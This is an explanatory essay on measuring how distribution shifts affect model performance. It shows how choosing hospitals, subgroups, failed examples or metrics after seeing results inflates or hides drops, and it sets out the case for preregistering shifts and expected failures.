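# Fixing distribution shifts in advance when measuring their effect on model performance

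## What a shift effect is and which choices shape it

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples, and its developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. The model is then used on different data. For example, a tumour detector may be used at a hospital that supplied none of its training slides, or an animal classifier on photographs from a new camera. A distribution is the pattern of inputs and correct answers that a body of data follows. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution behind a model's training or first test data and the one behind its current test data. Researchers commonly measure the effect of a shift as a drop in the model's score.

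The size of that drop depends on which two distributions the researcher compares. Some researchers choose the pair before testing, and others choose it after seeing where the model fails. When researchers choose it afterward, the drop they report tends to be too large and its cause hard to identify.

### The definition

Let X be an input, such as a chest X-ray, and Y its correct label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The source distribution, Pₛ, supplies the baseline score, and the target distribution, Pₜ, supplies the score to compare with it. The model f turns each X into a prediction. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction; the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average price over an endless supply of cases:

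Rₛ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pₛ

Rₜ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pₜ

shift effect = Rₜ(f) − Rₛ(f)

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes the two expected losses in much the same way. A positive shift effect means that the model does worse on the target, and under the simplest loss it equals the fall in accuracy. The definition allows an input's label to be uncertain, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does explicitly. This matters for X-rays, because two radiologists can disagree about the same film.

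A tester can't observe Rₛ or Rₜ directly, so they estimate each as the average loss on a finite sample. If the sample is drawn randomly from the population of interest, the estimate supports conclusions about the model's expected error on that population and about how two models compare there. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), many of the conclusions researchers want to draw from test scores go beyond these and need additional conditions.

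We use an invented example throughout. A classifier reads chest X-rays with 80% accuracy at its source hospital, and we assume this figure is exact. Twenty other hospitals are candidate targets, and each can supply 500 labelled test images. If the classifier gets 370 of the 500 right at one of these hospitals, its measured accuracy there is 74% and the estimated shift effect is 6 percentage points.

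Real drops are often smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* gathers six studies from 2022 to 2025. In one, the accuracy of a bone metastasis classifier fell from 92.3% on internal data to 91.1% on external data. In another, the AUC of a prostate cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

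### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of covariate, label and concept shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. The target hospital might see older patients, but a given film would get the same diagnosis at either hospital.

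In label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of features within each class, P(X|Y), does not. For example, an infection may become more common in winter while infected patients have the same symptoms as before. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this prevalence shift.

In concept shift, the same input has different labels in different settings. For example, a news story that counts as local in one city is world news in another, and two hospitals can use different rules for marking an X-ray as positive.

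Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups in the data. Suppose the classifier is right on 82% of ward patients and 62% of emergency patients, and emergency patients make up a tenth of the source. Its accuracy on the source is then 80%. At a target where emergency patients make up half, its accuracy is 72%, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten data sets with real-world shifts, uses the term only when every group in the test data also occurs in training, and usually scores a model by its performance on its worst group. *Change is Hard* (2023) also applies the term when some groups are missing from the training data altogether. The name of a shift is therefore not enough to determine which data to compare.

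Real hospitals rarely differ in only one factor. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, and the mean age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Mount Sinai films were also labeled positive when the radiologist had only raised the possibility of pneumonia, and most of them came from portable machines used on inpatients. The two sets of X-rays therefore combine label, covariate and concept shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one site and 447 of 449 at another, and the age profiles also differed.

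### The choices open to a researcher

Anyone measuring a shift effect has to make at least six choices, and can still change all six after learning of the failures.

| Choice | In the hospital example | What a researcher can do after seeing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Source | All patients at the home hospital, or only its ward patients | Take the baseline with the higher score |
| Target | Which of the 20 hospitals to report | Report the one with the lowest score |
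| Subgroup boundary | Patients over 65, or over 70 | Move the line to take in more errors |
| Dropped examples | Blurred films, doubtful labels | Adopt an exclusion rule that happens to spare the errors |
| Metric | Accuracy, AUC, share of missed cases | Report the one that falls furthest |
| Model | Which of several trained versions | Report the one that breaks |

The boundary, the exclusions and the metric are the easiest choices to revise, because they can be changed using the stored predictions, without running the model again.

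Researchers disagree about what to measure, and this affects the choice of source. The formula above keeps the model fixed and changes the test data. Koh and colleagues object that this does not isolate the effect of the shift, because the target may be harder. In their example, a model finds wheat heads in photographs, but wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is hard to count even for a model trained on it. They prefer to keep the test data fixed and compare a model trained elsewhere with one also trained on target data, and they did this for four of their ten data sets. *Dual-domain adversarial learning and feature constraint for unsupervised anomaly detection* gives a simple case with chest X-rays. On one test collection, a model trained on another collection reached 74.8% accuracy, and a model trained on the same collection reached 77.5%.

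For a hospital that is about to buy the classifier, the shift effect as defined here is the right quantity, because it measures how much worse the classifier will do there, for whatever reason. Finding out how much the model lost by training elsewhere requires the other quantity.

As for the target, Koh and colleagues state that they selected data sets with large performance drops for WILDS. They examined others, including object recognition for driving across different locations, but left them out because performance hardly fell. WILDS therefore cannot be used to estimate how common large drops are.

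Boundaries and exclusions can create a shift within a single pool of images. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, the source held images of adequate, good and excellent quality, and one of the targets held only the adequate ones. Performance dropped considerably on that target, although its images came from no new hospital or scanner. Castro and colleagues point out that ordinary data cleaning has the same effect, since removing noisy scans resembles a change of scanner and filtering patients by disease changes the prevalence. Such rules can be reasonable. Zech and colleagues kept only frontal X-rays because the NIH data contained no others, which reduced their third source, Indiana University, from 7,470 films to 3,807.

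The metric can even reverse the sign. When Zech and colleagues took a model trained on NIH films to Mount Sinai, its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 while its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 47.6%. They had set the decision threshold on each test set so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases, at the price of many false alarms. At NIH nearly everyone was healthy, so the false alarms dominated the accuracy. At Mount Sinai about a third of the films were positive, and the model got nearly all of those right. A researcher could report a loss or a gain from the same predictions. (AUC averages over pairs of cases and not over single cases, so it fits the formula only with that adjustment.)

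The choice of model includes the choice of training run. On the tumour data in WILDS, Koh and colleagues trained the same architecture repeatedly and got a mean accuracy of 70.3% at the new hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. Two teams could follow the same training procedure and get accuracies that differ by more than the 6-point drop in the invented example.

Statisticians call this kind of latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reviews the literature on it, including the result that repeatedly analysing one data set can mislead even when each step looks sound. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a comparison of methods for predicting survival in which changing the data sets, the metric and the way of averaging could give any method almost any rank.

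A prespecified shift is a source and target pair that the researcher fixed, along with the rule for sampling from each, before seeing any of the tested model's results on the target. A post-hoc shift is a pair that the researcher chose or redrew after inspecting the model's results or failures. The same two hospitals could form either kind of shift, and readers cannot tell which from the final scores.

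### Four claims that a drop may support

Suppose a team reports that the classifier falls to 74% at one of the 20 hospitals. Readers might take this as evidence for any of these claims:

- Some shift hurts this model: there is at least one hospital where it does worse than at home.
- This shift hurts this model: at this particular hospital its expected error is higher, by roughly the reported amount.
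- Shifts of this kind usually hurt: classifiers like this one generally lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital.
- A named property causes the loss: accuracy falls because of, say, the scanner.

To show that some harmful shift exists, a team can search only for shifts that hurt performance, as long as the failure it finds is not due to chance in the sample. To estimate the effect at a particular hospital, the team also needs to make sure that the search has not distorted the estimate.

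A claim about hospitals in general requires a sample of hospitals, however many images one hospital provides. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that current practice in machine learning can meet this requirement, because researchers seldom define the population their data sets are supposed to come from. In the study by Zech and colleagues, performance was significantly worse on external data in 3 of 5 comparisons. This is weak evidence that performance usually drops on external data, because the comparisons drew on only three hospital systems, and one of them, Indiana, had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a moderate drop.

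The claim about the scanner is the hardest to support, because hospitals with different scanners also have different patients. To examine prevalence alone, Zech and colleagues had to build artificial training cohorts that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. Dividing a performance drop among separate causes requires assumptions that can't be derived from the scores alone.

### Confirmatory and exploratory work

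A confirmatory test tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed before seeing the data bearing on it. An exploratory analysis searches through results to produce hypotheses, but does not test them. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a paper on natural language processing, recommends keeping the two separate through preregistration, in which researchers put their hypotheses and methods on record before seeing the data.

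The X-ray study shows what exploration can find. Zech and colleagues say they had no prospective analysis plan. They noticed that a network could tell, without error, whether a portable film from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. They then looked through the images by hand and learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one department's films were stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards. It is plausible that a pneumonia model exploits such marks, but nobody had thought to write down that hypothesis beforehand. To test it, a team would turn it into an expected failure mode (a prediction, recorded before the test, of how, where and how much the model will fail) and then collect new films.

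*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies the division to language models. The researchers first ran 14 existing models in 11 configurations on two tasks. On March 25, 2026, they preregistered the full protocol, including the rule for which future models would qualify. They used the first qualifying model to appear afterwards, Grok 4.20, for the confirmatory test. They labelled their results on five later models exploratory, although they followed the same protocol.

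Herrmann and colleagues describe a continuum between exploratory and confirmatory research, and they think most machine learning experiments that pass for confirmatory are closer to exploratory. Some researchers hold that the distinction matters little when the aim is estimation or prediction rather than a yes-or-no test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) replies that a team can preregister a quantity to estimate, a loss function or a metric as easily as a significance test, and that without such a record the team can adjust its choices until performance looks good. The reply seems right for shift effects, which are estimates and depend on every choice in the table above. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, asks whether developers stated in advance the scope, the intended claims and the criteria for excluding tasks.

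Researchers deal with this freedom in three ways. Some fix the shifts and the expected failures before the test, which makes the test confirmatory. Others search for the shifts that hurt the model most, because they care more about finding serious failures than about estimating each effect without bias. A third group chooses shifts as results come in, then corrects the estimates for this selection or confirms them on fresh data.

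## How choosing a shift after seeing failures inflates its effect

A researcher who has seen where a model fails can report the target with the lowest score, build a target out of the examples the model got wrong, or redraw a subgroup to include more errors. Even when made in good faith, each of these choices produces a shift effect that is too large, or larger than that of an ordinary shift of the same kind.

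### Picking the worst of many targets

Suppose the chest X-ray classifier is exactly as accurate at all 20 candidate hospitals as it is at home, so every true shift effect is zero. It gets 400 of each hospital's 500 test images right on average, but at any one hospital it will get a few more or a few fewer, depending on which images happen to be in the sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck:

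√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

If the team names one hospital before testing, chance is about as likely to raise the measured drop as to lower it, and the errors average out to zero over repeated tests. Testing all 20 hospitals and reporting the largest drop tends to overstate the effect, because the largest measured drop is likely to be one that chance increased.

The normal distribution gives the expected size of that drop. Measure each drop in standard errors, and let φ be the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability of a value below x. For the largest of n drops to equal x, one hospital must have a drop of x and the other n − 1 must have smaller ones. Any of the n hospitals can be the one with the largest drop, so

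E[largest of n] = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula for a value of any rank. For n = 20, the integral is 1.87. The worst hospital therefore shows a drop that averages 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, even though the classifier performs no worse there.

This inflation is an example of the winner's curse, in which the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed its true value. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that a researcher is most likely to select a candidate when its estimate is unusually large. Smith and Winkler (2006) pointed out in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional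 Validity*, list the top-ranked models on leaderboards among the winners whose estimates need a correction.

Testing each hospital for statistical significance doesn't solve the problem. A test at the 5% level flags any drop larger than 1.64 standard errors, or 2.9 points. Even if none of the 20 hospitals has a true drop, the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Similarly, the usual 95% confidence interval around the worst hospital's drop contains the true value, zero, only about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰).

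| Hospitals tested | Average size of the largest drop | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 23% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 64% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 99% |

All true effects in this table are zero. The inflation grows quickly over the first few hospitals and more slowly after that, so a team that looks at only five hospitals already gets more than half the inflation it would get with 20.

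The figures assume the team knows the accuracy at home exactly. An error in that baseline would move all 20 drops by the same amount, so it would not change which hospital looks worst or the average inflation.

The inflation doubles if the team also chooses the source. Suppose it has no fixed home hospital and takes the best of the 20 as the source and the worst as the target. By symmetry, the best hospital scores on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, so the average gap between the two is 3.7 standard errors, or 6.7 points. A reader who hears of only these two hospitals would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points for the difference and conclude that a gap this large has less than a 1 in 100 chance of arising by luck.

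Choosing which trained model to report after seeing the results can inflate the effect in the same way. On the WILDS tumour data, accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. If it is roughly normally distributed, the worst of ten runs is on average almost 10 points below the mean. A team that reported this run as typical of the training method would overstate the method's drop in accuracy by that much on average.

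### When some of the drops are real

Hospitals do differ, and a search for the worst one will find some real differences along with the luck. Suppose the true shift effects of the 20 hospitals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. Write β for a hospital's true effect and b for its measured effect, which is β plus sampling error. The variances of the two parts add up:

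variance of b = 2² + 1.79² = 4 + 3.2 = 7.2

The measured effects therefore have a standard deviation of 2.68 points, and the largest of 20 averages 1.87 × 2.68 = 5.0 points.

To find out how much of this is real, consider all hospitals that show a drop of 5 points. Some of them truly lose 5 points, but such hospitals are rare. Hospitals that truly lose 3 points and had 2 points of bad luck are more common. When the true effects and the errors are both normal, the average true effect among hospitals with a measured effect of b is

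E[β | b] = τ² / (τ² + se²) × b

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and se is the standard error. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, use this formula to correct estimates. The fraction is called the shrinkage factor, and it is the share of the variance in b that comes from true differences. Here it is 4 / 7.2, or 0.56. The team chose the hospital by its measured effect alone, so the fact that it was the worst of 20 adds no further information about β once b is known. The true effect at the selected hospital is therefore 0.56 × 5.0 = 2.8 points on average, and the other 2.2 points are luck.

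The model may well perform worse at the average hospital than at its home hospital. If the true drop averages 3 points, the estimate shrinks towards 3 instead of zero. The worst hospital then shows a drop of 8.0 points, of which 5.8 are real, so the inflation is still 2.2 points.

The shrinkage formula does not depend on how the team chose the hospital, so a reader who knows that true effects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points should discount a measured drop of 6 points to 3.3 points even if the team named the hospital in advance. The choice still affects whether the raw estimates are right on average. Across many prespecified shifts, they are, because the measured effects include underestimates as well as overestimates. A search for the worst target discards the underestimates. Van Zwet and Cator show that the raw estimate is right on average for any given true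 effect, but too large on average among cases that a researcher singled out for a large estimate.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated experiments. Among the experiments with significant results, the raw estimates were biased, and shrinking them removed the bias. The analysts knew the distribution of true effects, but a hospital team would have to estimate it, which is one difficulty with statistical corrections.

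A team that tests only one hospital can still exaggerate the drop in performance if it publishes only significant results, a problem known as the winner's curse. Suppose the true drop is 2 points. With 500 images, a measured drop is significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, so every significant drop overstates the true one. The test's power, or chance of detecting the true drop, is 20%, and van Zwet and Cator's formula gives an average significant drop of about 4.5 points, more than twice the true one. They prove that the exaggeration grows as power falls. Fixing the shift in advance removes the inflation only if the team also reports the result when it is small.

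### Picking the examples the model got wrong

A team can also select individual examples. If it collects the X-rays the classifier misread and calls them a hard test set, the classifier's accuracy on that set is zero by construction. The apparent effect of the shift then equals the classifier's source accuracy, 80 points. A better classifier, with 99% source accuracy, would show a 99-point drop on a set built from its own errors, and so would look more fragile than the worse one.

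When the team reruns the model on the items it failed, the result depends on why it failed them. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Suppose such a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, so that no item is harder for it than any other. It fails about 200 of them in the first run. In a fresh run on those 200, it gets about 160 right, and its score on them rises from 0% to 80%.

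A classifier that always gives the same output for the same input would fail all 200 again. There are also cases in between. Suppose a model always gets 700 items right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 200. It also fails about 200 items in the first run, and in a fresh run it gets 50 of them right, or 25%. In general, let m be the model's average probability of a correct answer and V the variance of this probability across items. Then

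fresh accuracy on the failed items = m − V / (1 − m)

If all items are equally hard, V is zero and the fresh accuracy is m. If the model always gets some items right and always gets the rest wrong, V equals m(1 − m) and the fresh accuracy is zero. All three models score 80% overall and 0% on their collected failures in the first run, so telling them apart requires a second run.

Some published test sets consist of such failures. People build adversarially collected test sets by writing examples while interacting with a model, with an incentive to find ones it gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on these sets provide almost no information about a model's abilities. If a model makes any errors, it should be possible to collect enough of them for a test set on which it scores zero. Models that closely resemble it should also do badly on that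 set, whatever their abilities.

Bowman extends the argument to humans. In many language tasks, annotators disagree because the question calls for judgement, and neither side is mistaken. Even a perfectly careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority and be marked wrong. One could collect those cases into a test set on which that person scores 0% despite being able to read.

He worries that later papers cite low scores without mentioning how the test examples were collected. For example, he found a paper that used results on one adversarially collected set to claim that language models ignore negation. He proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the evaluation was designed to trick it or a similar model.

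Bowman's argument is about absolute scores, and he treats using these sets to compare models as a largely separate issue. His argument is strongest for the model that the writers were trying to fool, because its score is fixed in advance. An unrelated model's score can still be misleading, even though it isn't fixed in advance. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial filtering, in which researchers remove the examples that a chosen model finds easy, left too many examples with disputed labels.

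The failures are still evidence that the model has weaknesses, but the score doesn't show how hard they were to find. On a test made up only of failures, a model that writers fooled once in five attempts and a model they fooled once in 5,000 both score 0%. Readers could tell the two models apart if the writers reported how many attempts they made.

Selection can make a target harder even when nobody looks at a model's errors. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, widely used to test image classifiers. Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-v2, to replicate the original. To keep the difficulty equal, they matched the images on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows what its label says. Models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

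Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed why the matching failed. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from only about ten annotators. The new candidates came from a pool of mostly less clear images, so a candidate with a high estimate was often a less clear image that its annotators happened to select unusually often. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. If many fair coins are tossed ten times each, a few will land heads every time. Those few look the same as coins that always land heads, but another ten tosses would reveal the difference.

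In the original readings, the average selection frequency was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNet-v2, so the replication looked slightly easier. When the team showed each image to 40 new annotators, the averages were 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2. After correcting for the bias, the team estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. On this estimate, about two thirds of the apparent shift effect came from selecting images on noisy readings.

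### Redrawing a subgroup around the errors

Moving the boundary of a group is harder to notice than picking out failures one by one. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate at every age, and a team measures its accuracy on patients over 70. The classifier misclassifies 25 of the 125 such patients in the team's data, so the measured accuracy is 80%. The team then looks at the errors and sees that the classifier misclassified five of the ten patients aged 68 to 70. It moves the boundary to 68, which gives 30 errors among 135 patients, an accuracy of 77.8%. It also sees only one error among the 20 patients over 85. It drops them, perhaps on the grounds that very old patients are a special case, which leaves 29 errors among 115 patients and lowers the measured accuracy to 74.8%.

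The measured drop has gone from zero to 5 points, and a doctor could defend either boundary. Yet the classifier would again score about 80% on a new sample of patients aged 68 to 85. Luck is enough to explain the cluster of five errors in ten patients. If you divide 500 patients into 50 groups of ten, one or two of the groups will have at least five errors by chance.

A search for the worst-performing groups is especially likely to pick small ones, because luck affects their scores more. With 50 images per group, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the worst of 20 equally easy groups will look about 10.6 points worse than it is. The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) therefore warns that such a search can mislead. It describes a method that requires a group's difference from the rest of the data to be both statistically significant and large enough. The significance test still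 has to allow for the number of groups searched, which can be enormous. With ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or whether a machine was portable, a team can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups, although many will overlap or be empty.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they look for the patients who benefit most from a treatment. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) points out that picking the subgroup with the largest estimated effect biases that estimate upwards.

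Machine-learning researchers have automated the search for groups on which a model performs poorly, which they call slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose expected loss exceeds the whole population's by more than a set margin, and which should be as coherent as possible. An algorithm can only estimate expected loss from a sample. If it estimates a slice's loss on the same images it used to choose the slice, the gap between the slice and the population is partly a result of the search.

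The description people give a slice can also mislead them. Suppose a data set has 200 photographs of stop signs in snow, and a detector misses 40 of them, the same share as in good weather. An algorithm might gather 20 of the missed ones into a slice. The detector fails on every photograph in the slice, and they all show snow, so an engineer would naturally conclude that snow causes the failures. The other 180 snowy photographs, which would correct this impression, are not in the slice.

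In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well such conclusions hold. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery algorithms on its results. They then showed slices to 15 people, who described the group of images on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers checked 180 of these descriptions by collecting up to 40 matching images for each, whether or not the model had failed on them, and comparing the model's accuracy on those images with its accuracy on the same kind of object in general.

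Participants were more often right when they saw slices from the algorithms than when they saw a random sample of errors, so the search helped. But whether a participant's description was correct had no significant association with how many images in the slice fitted it. Different participants often described the same slice differently. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites this work as showing that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does fine on the whole group the slice seems to represent. Researchers who find such a slice should therefore measure the effect on the whole group, with a boundary fixed before they look at the new images.

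### What a larger sample fixes

More data reduce the part of the inflation that comes from luck. In the earlier example of 20 hospitals whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the team could reduce this part by collecting more images from each hospital before picking the worst.

| Images per hospital | Measured effect at the worst-looking hospital | True effect there | Average true effect of the hospitals |
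|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.0 points | 2.8 points | 0 |
| 5,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0 |

With 5,000 images per hospital, the measured effect is nearly correct. The true effect at the selected hospital is larger than with fewer images, because the team more often picks the hospital that is really worst.

However, the last column does not change. The team may have wanted to know the classifier's average loss in accuracy when it moves to a new hospital, which is zero. The team instead measured, very precisely, the loss at the worst of 20 hospitals. That loss also depends on how many hospitals the team examined. With unlimited images, the loss would be 2.3 points at the worst of five hospitals and 5.0 at the worst of 100, even though the hospitals come from the same distribution. To measure the effect of a typical move, the team must not select hospitals by their results.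 The worst of 20 may still interest a hospital regulator who cares more about the worst case than the average, as long as the team says that this is what it measured.

Confirming that a model fails on certain examples or subgroups doesn't show how it performs on others. Running a model many times on each item reveals which ones it reliably gets wrong, but a test set made of those items will still exaggerate its error rate on ordinary items. Likewise, a very large sample can establish that a classifier is less accurate for patients aged 68 to 85. But if the team found this group by comparing thousands of groups, the result doesn't show how much accuracy usually varies between groups.

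Choosing the worst case also makes it harder to identify a cause. Suppose a hospital's true effect is the sum of independent contributions from its scanners, patients and labelling rules, and that these contributions vary equally between hospitals. The hospital with the largest drop will usually be unfavourable in all three. If the model loses 3.7 points there, each contribution accounts for about 1.2 points on average. A team that blames the hospital's unusual scanner for the whole drop would overstate the scanner's effect by a factor of about three. More images from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake.

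### Choosing a shift that hides a drop

A researcher who wants to show that a model is robust has the opposite incentive, and can use the same freedom to hide a drop. Suppose the classifier loses 3 points at the average hospital, with a standard deviation of 2 points between hospitals and 500 images from each. On average, the hospital with the best measured result out of 20 will show a gain of 2.0 points, while the classifier's true performance there falls by 0.2 points.

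Reporting a single hospital might make readers suspicious, so the researcher could report the best five. The measured effects at those five average to a gain of 0.3 points, and the paper could claim that accuracy held up at five outside hospitals. The true average loss is 1.2 points at those five and 3 points across all 20.

A small target sample can also hide a drop. With 50 images, a one-sided test at the 5% level will detect a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 74% only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher can report "no significant drop". Merging groups can hide a drop too, because a subgroup with many errors has little effect on the average of a much larger group.

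Selective reporting can reverse the result of a comparison. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares logistic regression and gradient boosting trees on 66 real data sets. Gradient boosting is better on average, but someone who reports only the five data sets most favourable to logistic regression can claim that logistic regression wins. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks whose set of tasks can be varied, where the apparent leader may rank first because of which tasks were chosen.

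The other demonstration comes from *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of data sets for classifying measurements over time. The paper presents a deliberately empty method and reports that it beat the baseline on 20 data sets, all chosen to make the method look good. It also quotes published papers that use only part of the archive, such as 48 of its 85 data sets, without explaining the choice. Those researchers may have had innocent reasons, but an outsider has essentially no way to check.

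## The case for fixing shifts and expected failures in advance

The case for fixing shifts in advance starts from the view that a result supports a claim only if it could have counted against it. If a team predicts before testing that accuracy will fall by about 6 points at Hospital 7, the result can show that the prediction was wrong. But if the team builds a test set from films its classifier misread, it will find a drop however good the classifier is, so the result can't count against its claim.

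How much a result should change a reader's mind depends on how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the team tests only Hospital 7, on 500 films, and reports a drop if it is significant at the 5% level. If the true drop is 6 points, the chance of a significant result is about 94%. If there is no drop, the chance is 5%, so a significant result is about 19 times as probable with a 6-point drop as with none.

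Now suppose the team tests all 20 hospitals and reports that at least one had a significant drop. Even if the team always detected a real drop, it would also report one 64% of the time when no hospital had one, so the ratio is at most 1.6. If the test set is made of the classifier's own errors, the score is zero whether or not the shift does harm, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the result is no evidence either way.

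### From clinical trials to psychology

Medicine adopted this rule because drug developers, who gain from trials that show a benefit, often hid or played down evidence that a drug failed or had side effects, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe in *PREP-Eval*. Most jurisdictions now require developers to register a trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, opened in 2000 and holds over half a million entries.

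Choosing subgroups in advance matters even when a drug works, because trial investigators can divide patients in many ways. Suppose a drug helps everyone equally, and the trial's overall effect is 5 standard errors above zero. The investigators then divide the patients into twelve equal groups by month of birth. Each group's standard error is √12 times as large as the whole trial's, so its effect averages only 1.44 standard errors above zero. Any one group then has a 7% chance of showing apparent harm, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does is about 60%. An investigator who named one group in advance would run only the 7% risk, while one who looked through all twelve afterwards could easily conclude that the drug is bad for people born in May.

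Psychologists adopted the practice later, after many published findings failed to replicate. Michelle Vaccaro reviews this history in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. In 2015, a large collaboration repeated a set of published psychology studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, only 36% of the replications did, and the replicated effects were about half as large. The winner's curse predicts such a drop when journals favour significant results.

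Researchers have since filed more than 100,000 public plans with OSF Registries, the best-known platform. Vaccaro interprets the early evidence as showing that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is weaker support than the replications provide, because researchers who preregister may differ from those who don't and may study different questions, so the gap might not be caused by preregistration.

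### The same freedom in experiments on AI agents

Vaccaro studies experiments in which researchers treat language models as participants, for example by having them play economic games or judge moral dilemmas. In many of these experiments, as in measuring the effect of a distribution shift, the researcher changes the situation a model faces and measures how its behaviour changes. She lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that a researcher could adjust after seeing results.

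| Group | Choices in the catalogue | One way to misuse them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | Model family, version, sampling settings, computing budget, fine-tuned or base model | Switch versions after the first results |
| Scaffolding and environment | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number of agents, timing of requests | Clear the memory between trials only if this helps |
| Prompts | Wording, worked examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions | Rephrase until the expected answer appears |
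| Experimental design | Tasks, scenarios, number of samples | Drop scenarios after the fact |
| Response processing | Parsing, refusals, validity checks, retries | Ask again only when an answer is unwelcome |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, covariates, number of metrics, outliers | Test many metrics and report the best |
| Reporting | Selective results, hypotheses written after the results, hidden pilot studies | Present a chance finding as the original prediction |

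Vaccaro worries that experiments with language models are both flexible and cheap. A researcher can change one in dozens of ways for a few cents each, and redrawing a subgroup in stored predictions costs nothing. Experiments on people also leave room for many choices, but having to recruit and pay participants discourages researchers from trying them all. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks cost little to run, but their test sets and metrics are fixed.

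To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a person's later estimate towards it. She combined nine models with three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. She calculated an anchoring index for each of the 2,430 resulting specifications. An index of zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

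The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, well beyond the human range. A researcher could therefore pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even pick three models from different families that agree and present them as a robustness check.

Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The range alone doesn't indicate how common each kind of result is. Some of the extremes may be noise, and the models may also truly differ. Her argument requires only that a reader who sees one published result from this collection can't tell whether it is typical.

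### When the prompts decide the result

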